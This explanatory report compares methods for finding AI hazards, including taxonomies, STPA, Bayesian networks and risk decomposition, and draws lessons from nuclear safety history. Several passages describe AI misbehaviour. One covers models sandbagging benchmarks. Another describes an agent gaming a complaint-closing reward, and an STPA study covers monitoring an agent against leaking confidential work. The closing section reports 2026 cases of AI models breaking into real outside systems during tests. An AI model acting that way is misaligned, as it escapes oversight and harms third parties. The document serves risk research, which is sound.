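Some individual links can be tested sooner. Jackson and colleagues suggest trials in which novices attempt a hacking challenge with and without an AI model. If a panel had estimated that AI raises novices' chance of completing a step from 20% to 40%, a trial could show whether that was roughly right. Such trials are practical for testing estimates about amateurs and small criminal groups. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers, so the espionage estimates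 will remain the hardest to check.

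## How do other academic proposals search for hazards?

SaferAI's numerical method starts from scenarios that its analysts have already chosen. Other researchers have put more work into the search for hazards. An assessor can use a taxonomy of AI systems or an analysis of unsafe commands to find dangers that nobody had written down, whereas pathway maps and Bayesian networks mostly organise dangers already identified.

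### Which older techniques are for searching

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed risk assessment techniques from other industries for use by companies that want to build AI as capable as people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They started with the international standard IEC 31010, added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten from the resulting list of more than 100.

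| Stage | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Identification: finding risks and their sources | Scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams, typologies and taxonomies |
| Analysis: understanding causes, consequences and likelihood | Causal mapping, Delphi technique, cross-impact analysis, bow tie analysis, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) |
| Evaluation: deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Checklists, risk matrices |

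Koessler and Schuett classify the Delphi technique as a risk analysis technique. In their description, the organisers write the questions and the experts estimate how likely the events are. They found only one study of Delphi's long-term accuracy, a 30-year exercise on the mental health profession in the United States. Participants correctly judged whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen, which is evidence that a panel can judge scenarios. But the facilitators had suggested all 18, so the study did not test whether a panel can think of scenarios itself.

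The sorting of techniques by stage is only a rough guide. Koessler and Schuett took it from the standard and note that some techniques cover several stages. In their overview of earlier work on AI, they list expert surveys under identification. The standard doesn't include STPA, so they placed it under analysis on their own judgement.

Of the identification techniques, taxonomies offer the clearest way to find new risks, because an analyst can combine categories and look for gaps. For example, Avin and colleagues classified global catastrophes in 2018 by the critical system affected, the way the harm spreads and the reason people fail to stop it. The only catastrophic AI risk they mentioned was weaponisation. Koessler and Schuett combined other entries from the same classification into a pathway it didn't include, in which food supply chains come to rely completely on AI, people trust the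 machines too much to notice errors, and the supply breaks down.

A company can combine only the categories its taxonomy contains, so Koessler and Schuett advise companies to maintain at least two complementary taxonomies.

### Searching with a taxonomy of the AI system

Wisakanto and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, base their whole procedure on a taxonomy. It divides an AI system and its surroundings into four categories:

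- *Capabilities* are what the system can do, such as planning.
- *Domain knowledge* is what it knows about fields such as biochemistry or human psychology.
- *Affordances* are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
- *Impact domains* are where harm ends up: individuals, society or the natural world.

Each category is divided into groups, then "aspects", then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim to cover every category, group and aspect. The hazards listed under each aspect are only examples, and assessors have to add their own.

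In what Wisakanto and colleagues call "bottleneck analysis", assessors go through the taxonomy one aspect at a time, imagining each at the highest level plausible for the system while holding everything else fixed. This helps them find the point at which more of one aspect makes a new kind of harm possible. For example, if a bank used an AI agent that handles complaints and can refund payments or freeze accounts, assessors looking at its access to accounts would consider what harm it could do if it could freeze any account without approval.

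The assessors also consider competence and incompetence separately. An incompetence-based hazard arises when an agent fails at something people want, as when it misreads a fraud alert and freezes the wrong accounts. Competence-based hazards come from success at something people don't want. An agent rewarded for closing complaints quickly might become very good at talking customers out of valid claims. Ordinary tests would probably catch the misread alerts, since accuracy is easy to score, but they might score the abandoned claims as good performance. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms. They also want assessors to look for combinations, such as an agent that can process thousands of accounts a minute but can't tell which ones are fraudulent.

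More thorough assessments also include pairs of aspects. Knowledge of psychology and access to payment records might each seem harmless, but together they could help the agent identify the customers easiest to put off. For combinations of three or more aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues rely on known threats and brainstorming, because there are too many to check one by one.

### Tracing harm in both directions

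Assessors then trace pathways from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system. Working forward, they might trace how a misread alert leads to frozen accounts, missed rent and evictions. Working backward, they might start with people's finances and ask what could leave a whole city unable to pay for anything. For example, all the city's banks might use the same AI model, and a faulty update could make them freeze accounts on the same morning.

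Someone testing a single bank's agent would probably not think of this, because one bank could correct the mistake within hours. To help assessors see such possibilities, Wisakanto and colleagues list ways in which harm spreads or grows. The bank example involves correlation, their term for many organisations sharing the same weakness. Another is accrual, in which small harms add up to a large one.

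This procedure can therefore produce a hazard that wasn't in its inputs when assessors push one aspect to its limit, combine two aspects, or work back from an impact domain. Since the impact domains cover much more than weapons and hacking, the new hazard could belong to a domain the developer had never considered.

But the taxonomy only supplies the questions. In the kitchen example, a heading such as "anything that burns fuel" would lead an inspector to check the boiler, but she would still have to know that boilers can leak carbon monoxide. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may stay too close to the listed categories and examples, and that the method can't fully deal with unknown unknowns. The method also has no fixed stopping point, so assessors decide when they have examined an aspect enough and record their reasons.

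Wisakanto and colleagues suggest looking for hazards in attack catalogues, incident databases and the AI Risk Repository, and having language models propose others for people to check. In their example, an assessor adapts phishing from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue into AI-driven phishing aimed at particular people. Hazards adapted this way are new to the assessment but already known in the field.

In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues credit Wisakanto and colleagues' method with "systematic coverage" of AI hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues claim less in the original paper. They say nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, and describe their method as a structured way of sampling them.

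### Does the search produce too many scenarios?

Assessors rate the severity and likelihood of every scenario in broad bands. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. Likelihood has nine levels. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

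For the citywide freeze, an assessor might estimate a 50% chance that the banks come to share a model, a 10% chance of a faulty update, and a 60% chance that the freeze lasts long enough to cause serious hardship. The product is 3%. A colleague who put the last figure at 40% would get 2%. If each band near the top spans a factor of ten, both results fall in the same band, so the two assessors don't need to resolve their disagreement.

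If members of a team disagree by more than this, they compare their assumptions in a process adapted from the Delphi technique. They don't have to reach a consensus, and the team keeps the highest well-justified estimate. The summary likewise shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects. Using the highest value prevents averaging from obscuring a serious scenario, but it can hide risks that add up. Ten independent pathways with a 1% chance each give a 9.6% chance that at least one occurs, although the highest figure is 1%. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could notice the accumulation.

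SaferAI has criticised this approach for producing an overwhelming number of scenarios, and a rough calculation supports this. If there were 50 aspects, for example, one competence scenario and one incompetence scenario for each would make 100 scenarios. The aspects would also form 1,225 pairs, and at half an hour per pair, one person would need about 15 working weeks just to consider them. SaferAI's human panel took eight weeks to quantify a single scenario, so nobody could quantify every scenario that way.

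Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately chose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. To limit the work, a developer can choose a shallow version, which considers only groups of aspects and skips the pairs, and assessors can start with the threats that seem most severe. But assessors judge severity partly from prominent threat models and published comparisons, so a hazard that nobody has written about, such as the citywide freeze, could rank low, and they might never return to it.

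SaferAI's criticism is right about estimation, but it matters less for identification, where a long, roughly ranked list is a reasonable result. A developer could use the taxonomy to search for scenarios and then apply SaferAI's more detailed method to a few of them. It would be difficult to choose those few without discarding the unfamiliar ones.

There is little evidence yet on how well the search works. When Wisakanto and colleagues published the framework, the workbook was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests, and full case studies were still planned. Expert reviewers particularly liked the two-way tracing and the attention to competence. Their approval suggests that the questions are sensible, but a trial would be needed to show that assessors who use them find hazards others miss.

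### Looking for unsafe commands

Fault trees and event trees usually treat an accident as a chain of failures. STPA also covers accidents in which every part does what its designers intended but the parts work together badly. In an aircraft braking example from Koessler and Schuett, the wheel speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is operating. The controllers that rely on the signal can then have a wrong model of what the plane is doing, although nothing has broken.

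An analysis has four stages:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states of the system that could lead to them. STPA calls these states "hazards", which is a narrower use of the word than usual.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands that go out and the information that comes back.
3. They ask how each command could become unsafe.
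4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The third stage is the main source of new ideas. Analysts ask the same four questions about every command, as in this example of the bank's agent freezing an account.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A thief empties an account that the agent never freezes |
| Giving it causes harm | The agent freezes an honest customer's account on the day her rent is due |
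| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent freezes the account after the money has gone |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The account stays frozen for weeks after the customer has proved who she is |

People give commands too, so the analysts ask the same questions about the employee who can switch the agent off. She might switch it off too late, or leave it off for so long that real fraud goes unnoticed. A red team that tested only the AI model would have no reason to look for either problem.

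*From Silos to Systems* (2024) had already adapted STPA into a guideline for examining how organisations develop AI systems and integrate them into products. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a company that uses an AI agent for its own research and wants to prevent the agent from sending confidential work outside. The scenario came from other researchers' sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius mapped the monitoring software, reviewers and staff around the agent, and asked the four questions about the commands that pass between them.

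Most commands had several unsafe versions. For example, staff might delay shutting the agent down after an incident, or a human reviewer might pass harmful work as trustworthy. Staff could also keep the agent shut down too long after dealing with the problem, which would set back the company's research. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommends it as a check on existing safety work.

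These discoveries are causes and pathways rather than new domains. The study takes its 18 hazards from a threat model that it assumes already exists, and follows one of them in detail. Showing how much STPA adds would require a direct comparison, such as having two teams examine the same system, one with STPA and one by brainstorming, and comparing their lists. Koessler and Schuett report that STPA's inventors claim it finds more causes than other techniques, but that its advantage remains disputed. STPA may find different causes rather than more of them, which would be a good reason to use it alongside another method.

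In the bank example, an STPA of one bank would be unlikely to uncover the citywide freeze, because the other banks lie outside the system the analysts drew. To find it, they would have to include all the banks, and perhaps the regulator, from the beginning. The taxonomy, by contrast, has no question that leads directly to an account staying frozen for too long.

STPA takes time to learn and carry out, but its repetitive questions may suit automation. Mylius suggests that language models could reduce the work left to human experts. The company would still have to decide which losses it cares about, and the analysis would cover only those losses.

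### Six risks given at the start

Chin begins with six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. All six are common in the literature, and leading developers usually run capability tests for the first three.

Chin describes each risk on seven dimensions. For environmental risk, the result looks like this.

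| Dimension | Question | Environmental risk |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | No |
| Competency | Does the harm come from AI's abilities or its failures? | Varies |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, AI or both? | Varies |
| Polarity | Does it involve one agent or several interacting ones? | Varies |
| Linearity | Do causes follow in a line or form feedback loops? | In a line |
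| Reach | Does the harm extend to outsiders? | Yes |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a consequence of another effect? | Direct |

In this short pathway, growing demand for AI leads companies to build more data centres, which need a lot of energy. Some of these run on carbon-intensive electricity, which raises emissions and harms the environment. Because the hazard is the data centre rather than a capability of the AI model, a developer that tested only capabilities would miss it. The map also shows where to act. Developers could make training more efficient, energy suppliers could provide cleaner power, and others could remove carbon afterwards.

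The map makes a known risk easier to manage but doesn't identify a new one. Chin says the six risks are not exhaustive and each pathway is only one possible scenario. Some of the similar risks the paper mentions, such as autonomous weapons, also come from earlier publications.

Chin presents the dimensions as an aid to systematic risk identification, and an assessor could also use them to look for gaps, as Koessler and Schuett did with the 2018 classification. Six of the dimensions have two possible values and one has three, which allows 192 combinations. None of the six risks combines deliberate harm with several interacting AI agents. An assessor who noticed this might imagine a speculator feeding false news to many firms' trading agents, so that each agent's sales set off more sales by the others. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", which Chin discusses as a precedent for gradual loss of control,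 interacting trading algorithms helped wipe out almost $1 trillion in market value within half an hour, and prices then recovered.

Many of the 192 combinations would probably reveal no hazards, and people would disagree about where a risk belongs. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, and the paper itself describes the order of gradual loss of control as variable in the text but lists it as first-order in the summary table. This subjectivity matters little in a search for hazards, because a category only has to prompt a useful idea.

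### What Bayesian networks add

In their January 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues focus mainly on judging whether a danger has crossed a threshold. They would draw the relevant factors as points, called nodes, connected by arrows that show which factors influence which. Each node has several possible states, with probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. In their main example, phishing with AI, the nodes could represent how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose their targets, how much of the work they automate, how many attacks they launch and how well countermeasures work.

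A smaller network with invented numbers shows the calculation. There is a 50% chance that criminals have a capable AI model. If they have one, there is an 80% chance that their messages are convincing and an 80% chance that they send them in very large numbers. Without one, each of these chances is 20%. Losses can cross the threshold only if the messages are both convincing and numerous. When they are, losses cross it 80% of the time if companies have weak email filters and 20% if they have strong ones. Weak and strong filters are equally likely.

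Convincing messages and large numbers each have a 50% chance overall. If they were independent, both would occur 25% of the time. But they share a cause, the AI model, so they tend to occur together:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

The chance is 34%, more than a third higher than the independent calculation suggests. SaferAI's simulation leaves out this kind of link.

The filters are part of the same network, so the analyst can see how much a defence helps and how that estimate changes with new information.

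| What the analyst knows | Chance that losses cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 17% |
| Companies have strong filters | 7% |
| Criminals have a capable model | 32% |
| Criminals have a capable model and companies have strong filters | 13% |

The calculation also works backwards. If losses cross the threshold, the probability that criminals have a capable model rises from 50% to 94%. An analyst could use this to look for the likely cause of an unexpected rise in crime.

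The network can't directly represent attacks that lead to better filters, which then lead to different attacks, because its arrows may not form a loop. Analysts can work around this by repeating the nodes for each year, but the network then becomes much larger and needs more data.

For a real network, Jackson and colleagues would combine test results, crime data and expert opinion. In one experiment they cite, an automated system that researched its targets got 54% of them to click on a link, about as many as human experts did and far more than the 12% for traditional phishing. Analysts can treat expert opinion as a small set of observations. Suppose experts expect 30% of people to click, and analysts give this opinion the weight of 20 cases. It then counts as 6 clicks out of 20. If 20 out of 40 people click in a later trial, the combined estimate is 26 out of 60, or 43%. The original opinion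 matters less as real observations accumulate.

Jackson and colleagues prefer this approach to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulations typically need historical data. SaferAI's simulations use expert estimates instead, which weakens this reason. The clearer advantages are that the approach represents links between factors and is easy to update.

Updating changes the probabilities in the network but doesn't add nodes. Suppose criminals give up email and start phoning employees with cloned voices. Losses from phishing emails would fall, and the network would indicate a lower risk, although the criminals had only changed their method. Someone has to realise that phone calls are missing and add them to the network.

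Jackson and colleagues propose several checks that could prompt this. One, which they call content validity, is to ask whether the network covers the whole domain or leaves out an important variable. Another is to test whether the network would have predicted real incidents. They describe a campaign in early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. If a network had rated such a campaign as nearly impossible, its builders would know that the probabilities were wrong or a node was missing. But they would learn this only after the attack, whereas they can look for missing variables beforehand.

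### The proposals compared

The proposals can complement one another. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest adding Bayesian networks to their pathways. The taxonomy would supply possible nodes, and the network would show how they interact. Of the four proposals, only the taxonomy regularly directs assessors to domains they may not have considered. STPA is better for finding new pathways within a system that the analysts have already defined. A Bayesian network is more likely to gain a missing factor when someone reviews it. Chin's pathways cover only the six risks unless a reader uses the dimensions to look for others.

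| Proposal | Starting point | How it can generate hazards | Use of experts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues: probabilistic risk assessment | Taxonomy of the AI system and the areas it could harm | Assessors push each aspect to its limit, combine aspects and trace pathways in both directions | Assessors propose and rate scenarios, and compare their reasons when they disagree | Scenarios with severity, likelihood and risk levels |
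| Mylius: STPA | Losses, hazards and a diagram of who controls what | Four questions about each command reveal unsafe actions and their causes | Analysts need to know the system, and language models could share the work | Unsafe commands, their causes and the safeguards needed |
| Chin: dimensions and pathways | Six risks from the literature | The pathways generate none, but gaps among the dimensions could suggest some | No panel; the paper draws on published work | Risk profiles and pathway diagrams without probabilities |
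| Jackson and colleagues: Bayesian networks | A threshold and the factors that affect it | The calculation generates none, but a review may reveal missing factors | Experts help choose nodes, estimate probabilities and check for gaps | Probability of crossing the threshold, which analysts can update |

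## Does breaking harms into steps reveal hazards nobody had listed?

Analysts who break a harm into steps find things they had overlooked. In SaferAI's work, these are mostly new factors in domains SaferAI had already listed, such as a step that matters more than expected or a pair of abilities that are dangerous only together. The case that this method reveals unlisted pathways or domains is much weaker, because analysts choose what to break down before they begin.

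### What a pathway can expose

Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that building a risk model is useful even without numbers. To draw the pathway, analysts have to write down everything an attacker must achieve and consider how AI might help at each point. Jackson and colleagues agree in their workshop paper and add that the exercise shows where evidence is missing.

Breaking an attack into steps can reveal a bottleneck, a step that holds up the whole attack. Murray and colleagues describe a cyber study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real cases involving AI. Rodriguez and colleagues counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources, then measured how much AI reduced the resources it required. In a hypothetical 200-hour attack, criminals might spend 120 hours finding a usable software flaw and 4 writing the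 ransom note. An AI model that writes the note instantly saves them 2% of the work, while one that halves the search for a flaw saves 30%. A developer that had not laid out the steps might test the model's writing, get an impressive result and worry about that ability instead of the ability to find flaws.

A pathway also shows how abilities combine. Suppose an attack has two steps, each of which succeeds 10% of the time without AI, so the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time. If AI raises only one step to 60%, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. If it raises both, the attack succeeds 36% of the time. A developer that became concerned when the whole attack succeeded 10% of the time would clear each ability if it tested them separately.

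Analysts can find missing tests by trying to match each step to a benchmark. In SaferAI's cyber scenarios, deception had no suitable benchmark. Until someone builds one, a model could become much better at deception without any change in its scores.

A risk model can also expose a weakness that all its steps share, such as error in the tests themselves. All of SaferAI's risk models depend on benchmark results, which can be too low if testers fail to draw out an AI model's full ability or if the model deliberately performs badly (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues point out that this would lower every estimate at once, whereas unrelated errors in separate steps partly cancel out. They expect that the chance of such a failure, if added to their risk models, would matter more than any other factor. They also expect larger networks of linked probabilities to reveal shared weaknesses that human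 experts miss, especially in cybersecurity and loss of control, but they have not built these networks yet.

These discoveries are useful, but they all concern harms that the analysts had already decided to study. This is true even of the long-input example from SaferAI's wider framework, where open-ended red teamers made the discovery and analysts used the existing biological pathway only to record it.

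### What happens before the first step

SaferAI's scenarios combine an actor, a target and a type of attack. The lists in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations in cybersecurity, and the cyber study covers nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues chose these mainly by favouring attacks that were common in past records and dropping implausible pairings, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets.

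Murray and colleagues included a few unfamiliar elements and looked for attacks that AI might make possible for the first time, for example by launching so many attempts that previously sufficient defences fail. But they concede that their selection favours historically common scenarios. Experts had suggested to them that AI might lead to new actors, such as an AI agent, attacking new targets, such as autonomous vehicles, with new methods, such as AI worms. Murray and colleagues thought the bias might be justified because novel scenarios were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

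Filtering by past frequency is a reasonable way to estimate next year's losses, because criminals will probably steal most of the money through methods they already use. But it works poorly for finding hazards, because it gives the lowest priority to anything that has never happened.

The methodology paper is not entirely consistent about how much the method covers. When Murray and colleagues compare the method with safety cases, they describe it as "designed to exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios" and suggest that a developer could cite its results as evidence that it had identified all key hazards. Elsewhere they write that analysts cannot and need not model every scenario, and that they themselves had to sacrifice breadth for depth. They also make no claim about slower, more diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. The more modest description fits what they did. A safety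 case would be weak if it relied on nine cyber scenarios to show that nothing important was missing.

Splitting a scenario into finer steps also leaves some possibilities out. An expert estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about break-ins, including odd cases she would never think to list. If analysts instead ask three narrower questions about phishing, software flaws and stolen passwords, the estimate omits every other way in. Murray and colleagues accept that a more detailed model will inevitably miss some real possibilities that an expert's overall judgment might have included. They therefore stop splitting a step when good data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. This protects the estimate, but analysts learn less about the step's inner workings, where an overlooked factor might be.

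### The leak term

The standard way for risk analysts to allow for routes they have not thought of is to add a *leak term*, the probability that the outcome happens through some cause outside the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important and say they don't claim to have included every path to success, but they set it to zero to keep their first version simple.

The calculation is short. If *p* is the chance of success through the listed routes and *λ* is the leak, and the two are independent, the full chance is

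1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *λ*).

Suppose attackers can enter a network by deceiving an employee, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. Both routes fail 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), so *p*, the chance of entry by a listed route, is 44%. If unlisted routes would work 10% of the time, the chance of entry by any route is 1 − 0.56 × 0.9, or about 50%.

The leak can matter more when an attack has many steps, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a low chance of success. In SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small companies, 6.4% of attacks succeed and the yearly damage is about $102 million. Adding a hypothetical 2% leak for attacks that bypass the listed steps, perhaps through a supplier that already has access to the victim's network, would raise the success rate to 8.3% and the damage to about $132 million. The same leak would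 hardly change the success rate of an attack that already succeeded half the time.

Leaving out the leak always lowers the total. How the omission changes the estimated contribution of AI is less predictable, because AI may or may not make the unlisted routes easier. In this example, AI raises the success rate through the listed routes from 6.4% to 10%, another invented figure.

| Treatment of unlisted routes | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
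|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6.4% | 10% | 1.6 |
| 2% with or without AI | 8.3% | 11.8% | 1.4 |
| 2% without AI, 8% with AI | 8.3% | 17.2% | 2.1 |

A risk model without a leak somewhat exaggerates the relative increase if AI mainly helps criminals follow known methods, but understates it if AI helps them improvise. Improvisation is one of people's biggest worries about capable AI agents, so the last row deserves serious attention.

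Setting the leak to zero does not necessarily exclude unusual routes, since experts who estimate a broad step such as "getting in" can include them in their answers. A leak term would not solve the larger problem of harms nobody listed, because it covers only other ways of reaching the same harm. In the ransomware model, it would include a break-in through a supplier but not an AI system that escapes from a test. Someone also has to decide how large the leak should be, and people are bad at estimating what is missing from a list.

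### Out of sight, out of mind

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they first published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The students estimated how many out of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

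Two other groups saw trees that lacked three of the six main branches. The researchers told every group that the categories probably did not cover all possibilities. One tree omitted the starting system, the ignition and mischief, which together accounted for 39% of failures in the estimates of students who saw the full tree. Those students attributed another 7.8% to "all other problems", so that category should have risen to 46.8% if students who saw the shorter tree had noticed what was missing. It rose to 14%, and they shifted most of the remaining blame to the branches they could still see. They attributed 43% of failures to the battery, compared with 26% in the group that saw the full tree.

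Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the cut tree | What it should have been | Share of missing causes moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
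| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the others. In the first row, "other" should have risen by 39 percentage points but rose by 6.2, or 16% of the gap. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. This seems a little harsh, since on the same cut tree the mechanics closed 41% of the gap and the students only 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics in the two groups, and even they missed more than half of what the researchers had removed, although they dealt with the subject every working day.

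Later research supports this more moderate reading. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully allow for the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and identified biased availability, the tendency to judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, as a broad problem. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to added to the effect. If availability is the main problem, telling experts to think harder about "other causes" may not help much. They would need a reminder of the missing ones, such as a second list from someone else.

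In a follow-up experiment, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a tree with branches removed also thought the car was less likely to fail. The incomplete diagram therefore distorted estimates of the overall chance of failure as well as each cause's share of it. This is worrying for SaferAI's method, because its panel estimated a fixed set of factors with no "other" branch. However, the students and mechanics were given a finished diagram, while SaferAI's analysts drew their own, revised it several times and had experts in the field review it.

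SaferAI has tested one such reviewer. The analysts took a cyber risk model with twelve probabilities and secretly replaced three of the estimates and their explanations with false ones. The reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, objected to all three. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the review process works, at least in cybersecurity. The result suggests that a good reviewer will catch a wrong estimate, but the car experiment concerned omitted causes. To test for those, the analysts would have to delete three steps or routes from the model and see whether the reviewer noticed they were missing.

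### What the workshop concluded about coverage

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modeling and AI governance. The organisers compared SaferAI's scenario method with the Bayesian networks of their own January 2026 paper, and combined the discussion with their later analysis. They aimed to clarify the open questions rather than settle them. They considered only catastrophic misuse, mainly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and parts of the loss-of-control problem.

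The discussion of coverage included the suggestion that many current risk models give only a lower bound, because the chosen scenarios may represent only a fraction of what could go wrong. The paper reports no votes, so readers can't tell how many of the 22 held this view. But the suggestion carries some weight because four of the paper's eleven authors, including Murray and Papadatos, work at SaferAI, and people seldom exaggerate the weaknesses of their own method.

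Modeled scenarios give only a lower bound on total risk, so they can give a developer a good reason to stop but a much weaker reason to go ahead. For example, a developer might have promised to keep the yearly chance of serious damage to infrastructure below 10%. If its modeled scenarios add up to 12%, and those estimates are sound, the developer knows it has exceeded its limit, because finding more scenarios can only raise the total. If they add up to 6%, the developer has learned little about whether it is under the limit, because unmodeled scenarios could push the total above 10%.

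Jackson and colleagues found no objective criteria for deciding when enough scenarios have been added. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has detailed catalogues of attacks and long records of incidents. Biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and loss of control also lacks historical cases to check a list against. The workshop paper includes methods for assessing coverage among its research priorities.

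Participants leaned towards using several risk models, as climate scientists do. If two models built on different assumptions agree, analysts can be more confident in the result, and if they disagree, the difference shows which assumption matters. This helps with errors that differ between models, but much less with a scenario that all of them leave out. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that groups share building blocks such as lists of attackers' steps. Sharing would save work and make results easier to compare, but every group would have the same gaps.

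### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty decades earlier. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US nuclear regulator, recounts that in 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for weapons, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Each link would be studied separately and the results combined. Within eight months the company realised that it could not produce realistic probabilities. Bartel reports that its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and that too few of them understood both reactors and statistics.

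By the 1970s, fault trees had made the task more manageable. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the three-year Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which involved more than 50 people. Its final version appeared in 1975, and two years later the regulator appointed a group of outside experts to review it.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the basic method sound but listed completeness as a persistent problem. They called it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing event trees and fault trees. Instead, they wanted analysts to show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. The Reactor Safety Study did not convince them that it had done so, and they doubted its conclusion that fires, earthquakes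 and accidents started by people added negligible risk.

A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama illustrates the problem. According to Slovic and colleagues, the cables that controlled the reactor's safety systems ran too close together, so a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. An analyst who treated the five as independent would have thought this practically impossible. If each failed one time in 100, for instance, the analyst would have expected all five to fail together one time in 10 billion.

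But analysts can also leave out ways that people avert harm. Lewis and colleagues cite the same fire as an example of people adapting during an accident. The Reactor Safety Study could not quantify this kind of adaptation, so it left it out, which they considered a major reason why its estimates might be too high. After weighing the study's omissions against its cautious assumptions, they could not tell whether its overall probability was too high or too low, but they concluded that its stated margins of error were much too narrow.

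Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on an earlier critique by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. The industry had an interest in the first conclusion. Still, the dispute shows that an incomplete risk model does not necessarily give a lower bound on the risk, because cautious assumptions elsewhere can outweigh what is missing.

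The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, about six months after the review. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and cooling water leaked out. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

To its credit, the Reactor Safety Study had already flagged the kinds of events that caused the accident, as SaferAI points out. Lewis and colleagues had listed them in their review as transients (disturbances such as the loss of the pumps), small losses of coolant, and human error. They had also complained that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding.

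A general heading such as "human error" is much less useful than a description of the particular error. Slovic and colleagues use Three Mile Island as an example of experts failing to consider how people's mistakes affect a technical system. Poor training and a badly designed control room led the operators to misdiagnose the reactor repeatedly. An analyst can add a probability to the tree knowing only that operators make mistakes, but redesigning the control room requires knowing how they will misunderstand the instruments.

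The Reactor Safety Study is an encouraging precedent for finding unlisted factors and pathways, but it provides almost no evidence about finding unlisted domains. Its analysts knew from the start that they were looking for ways to damage a reactor core and release radiation, and Three Mile Island was another route to that result. They were also studying a machine built from known parts. AI analysts have neither advantage to the same degree, and SaferAI's projects are far smaller.

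In their review, Lewis and colleagues recommended that people working with poor data use the method to map how accidents might unfold, state the limits of what is known, and resist pressure to quantify what cannot be quantified. This advice still seems sensible for AI.

### A test from the summer of 2026

SaferAI's forecast about novel scenarios covered roughly the year to December 2026, and events that year allow a rough check. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had disclosed the cases between July 30 and September 9. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their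 surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

Meta and Google confirmed similar events. CNN and The Indian Express covered them in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026), respectively.

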